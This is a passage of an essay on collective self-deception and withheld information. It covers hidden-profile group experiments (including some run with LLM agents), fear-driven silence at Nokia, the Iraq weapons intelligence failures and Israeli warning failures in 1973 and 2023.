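The figure of eight comes from hidden profiles, which experimenters build so that the facts everybody knows point to the wrong answer. In most real decisions, those facts probably point the right way, and a group that discusses nothing else will do fine. The experiments therefore show how badly groups do when shared facts mislead them, but they don't show how often that happens. Inquiries into disasters have a similar limitation.

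Students choosing an imaginary president may also have little reason to try hard. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, therefore paid people to find the best option and made sure that all members valued the same qualities. Their groups still chose an inferior option most of the time. Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, studied senior business executives who looked up their own facts about job candidates, so the researchers did not arrange which facts became common. Like the laboratory groups, the executives mentioned common facts more than facts that only one person had found, though apparently for different reasons.

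### What improves the decisions

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A good remedy therefore has to bring more unshared facts into the discussion, or stop members from dismissing them once they are raised.

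Real disagreement seems to help groups make better decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, gave 135 groups of three a choice among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even when every member was wrong, and better still when one member favored the best candidate from the start. This goes further than the experiments on devil's advocates, since the dissenters improved the result without having the right answer.

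Stasser and Titus expected the same benefit in their conflict condition but did not find it. However, their comparison was a weak test because only six of their groups started out unanimous, so there was also plenty of disagreement in the groups that were supposed to agree.

Other remedies change the procedure. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups following a formal advocacy procedure discussed more facts of both kinds than groups left to talk freely. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, people who listed and organized all the information about each option were more likely to identify both the best and the worst.

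A facilitator can help a group share information. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three strangers choose among candidates for a faculty job in an online chat. In two thirds of the groups, a language model summarized what people had said, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too quickly. The model had no information about which candidate was best or what the members had read. The best candidate was the unanimous choice in 32.6 percent of groups without the model and 56.5 percent of groups with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

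Even so, more than two groups in five failed. The groups that received public messages brought up an average of 2.3 of the six unshared facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. The task was also easier than a standard hidden profile, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate and the groups did not start out united behind a wrong one.

### Failure without a motive

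A group that fails at a hidden profile is not deceiving itself if its members have no motive to believe the wrong answer. The failure resembles self-deception because the members have the evidence between them, reach a false conclusion and judge evidence for it more favorably than evidence against it. But they need not want that conclusion to be true, and in several of these experiments people could win a prize only by getting the answer right. The members are at first misinformed, and if they still hold that conclusion after hearing all the evidence, they are biased.

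Participants may still have had a small motive, since people who have just written down a choice may want it to have been a good one. Faulmüller and colleagues did not rule this out. But wanting to have been right about a fictional professor is very different from wanting to keep a contract or a rocket program. If such a slight wish is enough, nearly every stubborn error will count as self-deception.

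Tests on language models also suggest that a group can fail this way without wanting the wrong answer. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave 65 hidden profiles to groups of AI agents built on 15 models. The groups were right 30.1 percent of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 percent of the time. On 18 of the tasks, making every agent disclose everything at the start raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 4 to 93 percent. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models and found that groups averaged 26 percent accuracy when agents spoke in fixed turns, and 83 percent when a controller program chose who spoke next and steered the agents toward unshared facts and doubts about the leading answer. It is hard to see what the models would gain from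 choosing the wrong option, though they may have picked up some habits of agreement from human writing.

These results make one of the four questions put to each case less informative, namely whether the group treated unwelcome evidence more harshly. Faulmüller's students had no stake in any of the applicants, yet most of them still stuck to their first impression. So a double standard shows that a group already believed something, but not by itself that the group wanted to believe it. Some of NASA's lenience toward the O-rings could have come from an honest early judgment that the joint was safe.

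The effect of an early opinion is easier to distinguish from the effect of interest when the two favor different conclusions. Suppose a company's engineers first suspect that a profitable product is dangerous. If only early opinions matter, the company should find it hard to drop the suspicion. If it drops the suspicion after one reassuring test, but keeps an early belief in another product's safety despite several tests that suggest danger, its interest in sales is the more likely cause.

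A few experiments have given group members a motive to withhold information. In 2009, the psychologists Claudia Toma and Fabrizio Butera had the members of some groups cooperate on a hidden profile and the members of others compete with one another. Competitors withheld more of the facts that only they had, were slower to give up their first preference and made worse decisions. The withholding was strategic, so it is closer to concealment than to self-deception. Their slowness to change their minds is harder to classify, but they wanted to beat one another and had no reason to want a particular candidate to be the best.

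In a closer test, researchers would pay the members of some groups if B won, whether or not B was better, and then offer each member a separate reward for privately naming the better option. If members of paid groups ignored the evidence for A and privately named B more often than members of unpaid groups, the payment would have changed what they believed. If they defended B in the discussion but privately named A, they would have been lying to one another. The experiment would still leave out the risk that an employee in a real organization who brings up an awkward fact may have to answer to a superior.

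## How bad news was held back at Nokia

In 2007, the Finnish company Nokia made about half of the smartphones sold in the world. By 2010 its share had fallen to about a third, its best phones were late and clumsy, and it had hired a new chief executive. It turned to Microsoft for software the next year, and Microsoft later bought its phone business. Many of the managers responsible for Nokia's software had foreseen these problems, but most of them kept quiet. Unlike the students in the hidden-profile experiments, they worked for people who could demote them.

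*Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) is the source of this account. It draws on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. The interviews began in November 2012, when everyone already knew the outcome. To limit hindsight bias, Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels about the same events, pressed them for specific episodes, and compared their answers with emails, slides and internal reports. They also sent their findings to 331 former Nokia managers and asked especially for disagreement. Only 37 replied, and all but three confirmed the main findings. This is mild support, since people who disagreed may not have replied.

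### Two groups with different fears

Nokia's top managers had fairly good specifications for the iPhone about a year before its launch, and the chief executive forwarded an email about Nokia's lack of touch screens with the note "Please take action on this." One top manager said his hair stood on end when he learned that the iPhone's operating system would build on Apple's computer software. Nokia's own system, Symbian, was outdated, and a replacement was years away. But he could not say so in public, because he was afraid it would hurt sales and because investors expected strong results every quarter. The top managers therefore pressed middle managers to deliver touch-screen phones quickly, without fully explaining how serious the threat was.

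The middle managers were more afraid of their superiors than of Apple. They described the chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, shouting at people in front of a room full of vice presidents. Another executive pounded a table so hard that fruit went flying. Reorganizations forced some people to reapply for their own jobs, and Finland had few comparable employers. In one meeting, a manager noticed an absurdly optimistic deadline but said nothing, his heart racing at the thought of challenging it.

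Bad news at Nokia became milder as it moved up the hierarchy. One manager remembered a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart before he showed it to executives. A software unit that expected to be late waited for another unit to admit a delay first, so it could ask for six more weeks. A senior software manager who refused to promise the impossible lost responsibilities because someone else was always willing to promise it.

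Top managers set their next targets based on these reports. Phones came out one or two years late, but in meetings they were always said to be a month or two from completion. Top managers therefore didn't start improvements that would take six months, because these would have seemed to delay a phone that was nearly ready. Each new model needed its own changes to Symbian, and the developers kept patching old code. The N97, which Nokia launched in 2009 to beat the iPhone, worked so badly that one top manager compared it to a cold shower.

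### Why people keep bad news to themselves

People hesitate to deliver bad news even when they have nothing to lose. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited people to compare deodorants and let them overhear that a man named Glenn Lester should call home about some very good, or very bad, news. When Lester walked in, nine people immediately gave him the full message if the news was good, but only two did if it was bad, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. The effect is named for keeping "mum" about undesirable messages. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson later found that people were slower to report bad test results than good ones only if they thought the test taker could see them, which suggests that they were protecting their image.

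Dibble (*On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, 2008) had 114 people tell strangers their test scores, which were high, medium or low. The lower the score, the longer people waited to share it, so people may hurry to share good news as well as delay bad news. In another of his experiments, whether the recipient was a close friend made no significant difference.

In 2000, the management professors Morrison and Milliken published a theory of why a whole workforce goes quiet. *Sounds of Silence* defines organizational silence as the widespread withholding of concerns by employees who think that speaking up is dangerous or useless. It traces this silence to managers who fear criticism from below and who assume that employees are selfish, that management knows best and that agreement is healthy. Such managers seek little feedback and react badly to what they get. Employees talk to each other and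 conclude that they should keep quiet, sometimes on weak evidence, such as a dissenter who missed a promotion for some other reason. Managers may then mistake the silence for agreement.

Much of this fits Nokia, where stories of the chairman's temper circulated widely. When middle managers asked critical questions, a typical answer was "Don't challenge me, but focus on implementation." But the theory assumes that managers fear criticism, and Nokia's top managers were more afraid of competitors and investors. That fear led them to put more pressure on their staff, which helped to silence the staff.

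Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, asked 40 full-time employees what they kept from their bosses. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to raise a concern they thought important, most often about the performance of a colleague or a boss. The reasons they mentioned for silence included fear of a label such as "troublemaker" (30 percent of the 40), damage to relationships (27.5 percent), the futility of speaking up (25 percent) and punishment (22.5 percent). Of the 34, 26 said that colleagues also knew about the problem and were uncomfortable raising it. Because these 26 knew that others shared their view, their silence was not pluralistic ignorance.

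The 85 percent figure is easy to misread because it is the share of participants who had ever kept quiet, not the share of concerns they withheld. Someone who raised nineteen problems and withheld the twentieth would be among the 34. The sample was also limited to part-time business students who had volunteered for a study of speaking up.

These fears need not come from experience. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. One example is the belief that a boss will take offense at criticism of a procedure because he identifies with it. Kelman (2012), in *Innovation*, reports that the participants had seldom experienced what they feared. Their beliefs predicted whether they spoke up, but their descriptions of how their bosses behaved did not. Kelman concludes that such employees are afraid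 of their own shadows. That goes too far, because employees who keep quiet give even a punitive boss no reason to punish them. But the finding suggests that employees may stay silent even after the boss who silenced them has left. At Nokia, middle managers feared top managers in general, including those who did not shout.

### Five layers of management

Even a mild reluctance adds up in a hierarchy. Suppose a warning must pass through five layers of managers, and each layer independently passes it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the top is

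0.8^5 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. If each layer passes on good news with probability 0.98, good news arrives about 90 percent of the time. A project that produces ten pieces of good news and ten of bad will then look, from the top, like nine successes and three problems. Yet every manager in the chain passed on most of the bad news.

In this calculation, a warning either gets through or does not, but Nokia's managers often understated bad news instead of withholding it. If each of five layers of management cuts a fifth from the figure it receives, a twelve-month delay is reported to the top as about four months. Each manager is unlikely to feel very dishonest, because none of them has hidden the delay.

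Repeated reports help only if different people handle them. With three independent warnings, the chance that at least one arrives rises to about 70 percent, but a single frightened vice president who handles all three can stop them all.

In a 2010 study based on 89 interviews at a large technology company, James Detert and Linda Treviño found that leaders two to five levels above an employee also influence whether the employee speaks up, according to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*. One feared executive could therefore make people at several layers less likely to pass on a warning. If the probability of passing it on fell from 0.8 to 0.6 at all five layers, the warning would reach the top only 8 percent of the time.

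An executive who knows that subordinates filter bad news can correct for it. Nokia's top managers could have done so, because one phone after another arrived long after reports had called it nearly finished. But one of them said he realized only later that people had been filtering what they told him. The number of management layers was probably not the main obstacle, because Nokia's software managers often dealt with top managers directly and kept quiet in front of them. At NASA, by contrast, structural secrecy kept warnings from officials who were not part of the discussion.

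### Other explanations of Nokia's decline

Fear may explain why Nokia's top managers misjudged their software, but not why the company lost. Apple had a mature operating system to build on. Honest reports would not have given Nokia one, but they might have persuaded it to give up its own software sooner. Samsung adopted Google's Android, and its share of the smartphone market rose from 4 percent in 2009 to 8 percent in 2010.

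Strategy mattered too. Nokia ran 40 to 50 product programs a year, which fragmented its software work, and it kept its own operating system in the hope of lasting profits. A company whose employees were not afraid could have made the same choices.

In an article on the website Paul Writer, Huy and Vuori reject three common explanations: that Nokia's technology was inferior, that the company was complacent and that its leaders did not see the iPhone coming. They have good evidence that the leaders did see it coming, but their own interviews support the other two explanations. Top managers knew that Symbian was inferior, and a consultant recalled Nokia as one of the most arrogant companies his colleagues had dealt with. In their academic paper, Huy and Vuori are more careful and do not claim that fear was the only cause.

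That paper also compares Nokia with Apple, where Steve Jobs frightened his managers and was worried about Google. But Jobs knew the product well and spent part of every day for six months refining the iPhone's display, so his staff could hardly mislead him about it. Nobody in Nokia's top team had real software expertise. This suggests that fear does the most damage when the people at the top cannot check what they hear, though the evidence about Apple comes largely from a biography of Jobs.

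Another weakness of the interviews is that the story of fear suits nearly everyone who told it. A middle manager would rather have been too scared to speak than wrong about the schedule, and an executive would rather have been misled than have ignored a warning. Some evidence of fear predates the collapse. In 2007 a Finnish newspaper reported that fear was driving Nokia's employees into unions, and a consultant's report noted a lack of courage at the company. These sources show that people were afraid, but not that fear changed what they reported. The most believable witnesses are probably those who admitted something that made them look bad, like the manager who remembered altering the chart.

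### What gets people to speak

NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which feeling powerless led people to withhold suggestions and concerns. The effect was significantly smaller when employees saw their supervisor as open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*. In 1986, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a public utility. Those who trusted their supervisors distorted information less, and those who were unsure of their own role distorted it more, The Decision Lab reports. Surveys like these cannot establish whether trust makes employees more truthful, since supervisors may also be friendlier to people who tell them the truth.

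Detert returned to the subject in 2025 with *What You Still Can't Say at Work*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that offers leaders techniques for breaking unwritten rules against speaking up. His examples of forbidden remarks include that bosses get most of the credit and that employees do not trust key leaders. Both criticize the people who would have to listen, as did many of the concerns in the 2003 interviews. The article does not test these techniques.

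Morrison and Milliken recommend rewarding people who bring sensitive information and letting them report it anonymously. Either might have helped at Nokia, but a few managers there spoke plainly without them. One was a software leader who had earned millions of euros and had little to fear from his superiors. According to a colleague, the company completely sidelined him. Encouraging people to speak achieves little if their superiors cannot bear to listen. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) addresses this problem and credits a shared approach to regulating top managers' emotions with helping Nokia change from a phone company into a networks company.

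### Whose self-deception it was

The software managers who promised impossible dates knew the state of the software and misled their superiors, more from fear than calculation. One compared it to putting off the dentist while knowing that the tooth will only get worse. Many middle managers, however, were sincerely wrong about the competition. They called the iPhone a bad phone because it lacked a fast 3G connection, and they compared Nokia's future models with products its rivals were already selling. They were partly flattering themselves and partly misinformed, since top managers played down the threat in public.

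The top managers made the opposite mistake, because they were right about Apple but wrong about their own software. One said he had sensed his subordinates' nervousness without realizing what it would lead to. People who believe a lie are normally misled rather than self-deceived, but the top managers had encouraged the lies they were told. They favored optimists over doubters, and when a manager warned of a delay of at least six months, they answered that people would just have to run faster.

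Some also admitted to a motive for their beliefs. One said that a big change takes so long that "you don't want to believe it." Another said they had believed in their software partly because the alternative, becoming a mere hardware manufacturer, was horrible. This resembles the social self-deception Roy Dings described, except that the people who made it possible were frightened rather than like-minded.

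An executive may shout only to speed up the work, without suspecting that he is also stopping people from warning him, so harshness alone does not show self-deception. His response to the warnings he still gets, and to yet another phone arriving a year late, is better evidence. Nokia's top managers kept trusting the same kind of report for years. They did eventually face the facts, at least in part, since Nokia repeatedly delayed its N8 phone, launched in 2010, because tests showed that it was not good enough.

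The case for calling Nokia itself self-deceived is stronger than it was for the imaginary company whose defect reports needed three signatures, because nobody in that company had a motive for keeping defects from the board. At Nokia, people at two levels were afraid, and their fears determined which evidence the operative members received and believed. Many employees did lie to others, which a skeptic could say isn't self-deception, but they lied mostly because the executives had made it so risky to tell them the truth.

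## Intelligence failures over Iraq's weapons and attacks on Israel

Unlike Nokia's executives, who heard too little bad news, the American intelligence agencies reported a danger that did not exist. In October 2002, they told the government that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, in the view of most agencies, was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles and no revived program. The agencies had discounted reassuring evidence. In 1973 and 2023, Israeli military intelligence made the more familiar mistake of underestimating a real danger.

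### An estimate written in 19 days

In September 2002, shortly before a vote on war, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. These estimates are the intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgments. Work began on September 12, and the agencies approved the estimate on October 1. Four officials borrowed language from older papers for the draft. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), nobody sent the draft to outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced it told the committee that outsiders would have been "an amen chorus" because nobody had a different view, but two government departments had recorded different views in the estimate itself.

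In the *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the agencies wrote flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons." They thought it probably had at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents and possibly 500, though they admitted to having little specific information. The Senate committee traced this figure to a chain of inferences. Analysts had seen a tanker truck that they associated with chemical or biological weapons. From this they inferred that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons around, and from that they inferred that it was making more of them. If each of these three steps had a 70 percent chance of being right, given the one before, the whole chain would hold only about a third of the time:

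0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34.

The drafters did not carry the doubts forward from one step to the next, so readers saw only the conclusion.

### The aluminum tubes

In 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were rotors for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The government's centrifuge experts at the Energy Department disagreed, because the tubes' walls were too thick and their dimensions matched an artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

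The CIA then tested the tubes without inviting those experts. One of its analysts told the Senate committee, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." A Pentagon rocket specialist said the CIA's analysts had encouraged him to rule out rockets. George Tenet, who ran the CIA and was responsible for coordinating all the agencies, said he learned of the disagreement only in September 2002, although the agencies had been arguing about the tubes since the spring of 2001.

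The estimate included the doubts, but they did not affect its main conclusion. It noted in parentheses that the Energy Department thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had revived the program. It thought the tubes were far more likely to be for rockets, partly because Iraq wanted so many and had made so little effort to hide the purchases. This dissent appeared at the end of the key judgments and in an annex.

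The CIA published an unclassified version a few days later. It mentioned that some unnamed specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but left out the State Department's broader dissent. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* highlights the missing passages. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American research institute, concluded that the intelligence agencies had themselves misrepresented the intelligence.

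Politicians were even less cautious. *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, 2004) reported that Vice President Dick Cheney had already told Republicans in Wyoming that the tubes were "irrefutable evidence." Tenet told the New York Times that he had made clear to the White House that the nuclear case was weaker than the chemical and biological one.

In late 2002, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency returned to Iraq, and everything they saw fitted the rocket explanation. The CIA responded that Iraq was fooling the inspectors.

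### Curveball

An Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball", who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. The Americans based their belief in these mobile laboratories mainly on his account, and that belief was their main reason for judging that Iraq's biological program had grown since the 1991 Gulf War. They could not regularly question him themselves, and the Pentagon officers responsible for the case mostly translated the German reports and passed them on.

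Satellite photographs showed a wall where Curveball had said trucks drove out of a building. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. Some CIA officers had heard doubts about Curveball's reliability, but the agency did not share these doubts with most biological weapons analysts elsewhere in the government.

In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the United Nations. A CIA officer later said he had warned Tenet by telephone not to rely on Curveball, and that Tenet had answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet and his deputy did not recall such warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Another CIA official had emailed a worried colleague that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or had not said. That official sounds resigned rather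 than self-deceived. In 2011, Curveball admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made the story up.

### Groupthink, poor methods, pressure or a reasonable guess

The Senate committee blamed groupthink. It found that analysts and collectors treated sources who denied that Iraq had weapons as lying or ignorant, but valued sources who said it did. Nobody used the agencies' established methods for challenging assumptions, such as devil's advocates. The double standard is well documented, but "groupthink" is a loose name for it. Janis used the term for small, close groups, while these analysts worked for large, competing agencies, two of which dissented. They behaved more like the students in the hidden-profile experiments, who formed an early preference and then discounted the facts against it.

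A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb blamed the errors about Iraq's weapons on poor methods. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" and faulted them for collecting little good information, analyzing it badly and not making clear how much they had assumed. It also concluded that the agencies had told the president what they believed. Poor methods explain why there were so many errors, but not why most of them made Iraq look more dangerous.

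Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysis. But Paul Pillar, one of the four officials who had managed the estimate, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had already decided on war and wanted intelligence to justify it. Analysts knew which findings would be welcome and could lean that way without an order, or even without noticing. Asking analysts whether anyone forced them to change a conclusion will miss this kind of influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) complained that the commission had kept to a narrow mandate, so nobody could tell whether the White House had pushed the agencies too little or too much.

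The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the agencies more credit. In his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*, he argued that it was reasonable to infer that Iraq had weapons, but that the agencies were too sure of it. Iraq had once had these weapons, lied about them and obstructed inspectors. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also suspected it still had some, which is hard to blame on pressure from Washington. Better analysts would have expressed more doubt, but would probably have reached the same conclusion.

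A calculation shows how an honest analyst could remain confident after a failed search. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that Iraq has weapons, and thinks that if it does, an inspection has an 80 percent chance of missing them. After one inspection finds nothing, her confidence should be

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.88.

One inspection that found no weapons would barely change the estimated probability that Iraq had them, but ten independent inspections with the same result should have lowered it to about 49 percent. Inspectors carried out hundreds before the war. These were not really independent, since a government that can fool inspectors once may be able to do it again, but they should still have prompted a new assessment.

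In *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017), Jervis calls it a puzzle that neither American nor British agencies reconsidered in the last month before the war. He suspects that the American officers had realized by the end of 2002 that war was coming whatever they said, and had largely stopped doing serious, unbiased work. He is less sure that this was true in Britain.

Jervis's explanation works best for the general belief in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. But the tests of the aluminum tubes and the failure to reconsider in 2003 are much harder to explain without a motive.

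### What British leaders believed and what they told the public

The British inquiries distinguished between whether leaders believed Iraq had the weapons and whether they described the evidence honestly. In 2004, Lord Butler's inquiry found no deliberate distortion, but it concluded that the claims in the government's public dossier went as far as the intelligence allowed and that the dossier left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair had written that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

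Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that this certainty was not justified. It pointed out that Blair had stated his own belief instead of the more careful judgments of his intelligence committee, though it did not question whether he held that belief. A leader can therefore be sincere about a danger and still mislead people about the evidence for it. Some of that evidence was odd. Jervis notes that Britain's foreign intelligence service found one source's description of glass spheres full of poison gas credible, while also noticing that they closely resembled a weapon in the film *The Rock*.

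### Galeotti's account of political self-deception

In *Bush and the Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Galeotti, 2018), a chapter of her book *Political Self-Deception*, the Italian philosopher Anna Elisabetta Galeotti argues that self-deception led George W. Bush's administration to genuinely believe its claims about Iraq's weapons. She rejects the views that the administration lied or made an honest mistake.

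*Political Self-Deception revisited* (Galeotti, 2020), a reply to critics, describes the process of self-deception. Someone wants a statement to be true, and evidence against it makes the wish more anxious. The person sincerely tries to check the evidence, but the wish biases the examination and produces the false belief. Galeotti compares this to the invisible hand in economics, because each step is deliberate but nobody intends the result. In a government, different people can take these steps. One adviser looks for evidence that will please the leader, the leader's approval convinces a second adviser, and a third has doubts but is afraid of falling out of favor.

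Galeotti's best argument against the lying theory is that liars would have planted weapons in Iraq, or at least avoided the long and embarrassing search for them. Dentith (2019), in *Politics, Deception, and Being Self-Deceived*, replies that conspirators can succeed in starting a war and still handle the aftermath badly. Dentith also accuses Galeotti of reading minutes and diaries too trustingly, since politicians may write them to excuse themselves, much as Julius Caesar wrote up his wars in Gaul to win support in Rome. This warning is fair, but some of the evidence for sincerity does not come from documents. For example, American troops advanced into Iraq wearing suits to protect them from chemical weapons.

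A more serious difficulty is that, by her definition, a belief is self-deceived only if the available evidence would have led someone without the wish to the opposite conclusion. If Jervis is right, the belief that Iraq had some chemical or biological weapons does not meet that condition, though the belief that the tubes were for centrifuges probably does.

Moore (2020), in *Reality check*, doubts that an impartial observer could settle such questions. He argues that how much proof people should demand depends on which mistake they think would be worse, and impartial people disagree about that. He would include people with opposing wishes in the discussion, so that each side can expose the other's bias. Galeotti replies that the observer need only be free of the particular wish that distorts the leader's judgment. She doubts that mixing biases would help where everyone depends on the same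 leader, and fears that a devil's advocate inside such a group might be deceived too.

Galeotti also claims that self-deception is easier to predict than lying, because it tends to arise in crises when leaders must decide quickly. Baderin (2020), in *From political self-deception to self-deception in political theory*, offers a counterexample. The British officials running Universal Credit, a welfare reform that took many years, faced no sudden crisis, yet a parliamentary committee accused them of denying adverse evidence. She adds that researchers have also identified some conditions that make lying more likely.

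The critics also disagreed with Galeotti about blame. She holds self-deceivers morally responsible for letting their wishes distort their judgment. Erez (2020), in *What is political about political self-deception?*, objects that it may be impossible to trace responsibility through a group, especially if the group can be self-deceived when none of its members is. He argues that leaders should answer politically for disastrous decisions whatever the cause, even if someone else deceived them. This rule is easier to apply because nobody has to establish what a leader was thinking. But it treats a president who ignored warnings the same as one who never received any, and most people would blame the first more.

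### Israel's assumption in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Israeli military intelligence had considered war unlikely because it assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, such as long-range bombers, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis still call this assumption "the conception." The part about Egypt came from good secret sources, but Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had dropped the weapons condition in late 1972.

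When Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal, analysts took it for an exercise. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in Israel's southern command, wrote on October 1 and 3 that the exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass the papers on. When the families of Soviet advisers then began leaving Egypt and Syria, Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, was worried but still thought war unlikely. That spring, he had correctly doubted that an attack was coming, while Israel made expensive preparations for one.

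The conception was precise and should have been easy to test, but the analysts were watching for the wrong sign, the arrival of the bombers. Until the bombers arrived, the analysts could explain away a troop buildup of any size.

After the war, military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its own assessments. Its nickname is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely." In 2020, Erez cited the department as a prominent example of how a government can organize dissent without involving the public.

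### The warnings before October 7, 2023

Fifty years and a day after the 1973 attack, the Palestinian group Hamas broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. The Israeli military published the main findings of its own inquiries in February 2025. Officers had assumed that Hamas was deterred and preferred to govern Gaza in peace. They had prepared for raids at up to eight points along the border, but Hamas used about 60 routes.

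More than a year before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli military intelligence obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack and dismissed it as unrealistic. In July 2023, an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza called her scenario imaginary, according to emails that the *New York Times* obtained. On the night before the attack, Hamas fighters activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Commanders discussed this and other signs but did not expect an imminent attack, partly because similar activity had not led to one before.

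In November 2025, a panel of former officers led by the retired general Sami Turgeman judged several of the inquiries inadequate and wanted a fuller account of how the military had handled the plan. But the plan stands out much more in hindsight than it did at the time, when it was mixed in with other material on Hamas.

The devil's-advocate department still existed in 2023, but having it was not enough to prevent the failure. Israeli news outlets have reported that its head warned in writing, weeks before the attack, that Hamas might start a major confrontation. If the reports are right, the department did its job and was ignored, but if it did not challenge the assumption about Hamas, its own staff shared that assumption.

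The department may have corrected other mistakes that never led to an inquiry, so this failure does not prove it useless. But the failure fits the laboratory finding that people learn less from an assigned critic than from a sincere one. Israel had sincere critics both times, Siman-Tov and the analyst of 2023, but both were too junior to make anyone act. Letting such people take a warning past their immediate superiors might help more than adding another official skeptic. Keeping enough soldiers on the border to withstand an attack that intelligence failed to predict might also help more, though soldiers are expensive and Israel wanted them elsewhere.

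### The four questions put to Washington and Israel

Everyone who read the estimate carefully had seen the evidence about the tubes, but the doubts about Curveball stayed mostly inside the CIA. In Israel, the analysts and commanders responsible for Gaza had the attack plan in 2023. In 1973, Zeira had the reports of Egyptian troops but not Siman-Tov's papers.

The benefit of believing in Iraqi weapons is less obvious. Bush's circle gained a public case for a war that it wanted for several reasons. The analysts' motive was closer to fear of missing another threat, because they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and failed to detect the plot behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. That fear was a good reason to warn that Iraq might have weapons, but not to write that it "has" them. In Israel, believing that Hamas was deterred saved money and let the army concentrate on Lebanon,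 Iran and the West Bank. Taking the attack plan seriously would have meant admitting that the policy of deterring Hamas had failed.

American and Israeli agencies judged unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. American analysts believed sources who reported weapons and distrusted those who denied them. Israeli analysts accepted Hamas's restraint during recent fighting as a sign of its intentions, but dismissed its written plan as a fantasy. As in the hidden-profile experiments, early opinions could explain much of this even if the analysts had no wish to reach a particular conclusion. But early opinions do not explain why CIA analysts set out to prove what they wanted to about the tubes.

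Most of the people involved seem to have believed what they said about the danger. The analysts outside the CIA who trusted Curveball were misinformed, and the dissenters at the State and Energy Departments were not deceived about the tubes. Self-deception best describes the CIA's tube analysts, and probably also the American and British leaders who did not reconsider when inspectors came up empty-handed in early 2003. It also describes the Israeli commanders' belief in 2023 that Hamas could not carry out a plan they had watched it rehearse. They had some reason to think that Hamas did not want a war that autumn, but much less reason to doubt its ability to carry out the plan.

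## Public silence about climate change and mass killing

Unlike the secret evidence about Iraq's weapons and Hamas's plans, the evidence of climate change is reported in newspapers, and most people accept it. Sociologists have tried to explain why people nevertheless say so little about climate change and go on living much as before.

### A warm winter in Norway

In the winter of 2000 to 2001, the American sociologist Kari Norgaard interviewed residents and observed daily life in a rural town in western Norway, which she calls Bygdaby in *Living in Denial* (2011). The first snow came two months late, nobody could fish through the ice, and the ski industry had to spend heavily on artificial snow. Newspapers linked the weather to global warming, but Norgaard found that residents did not write letters to the editor or put pressure on politicians.

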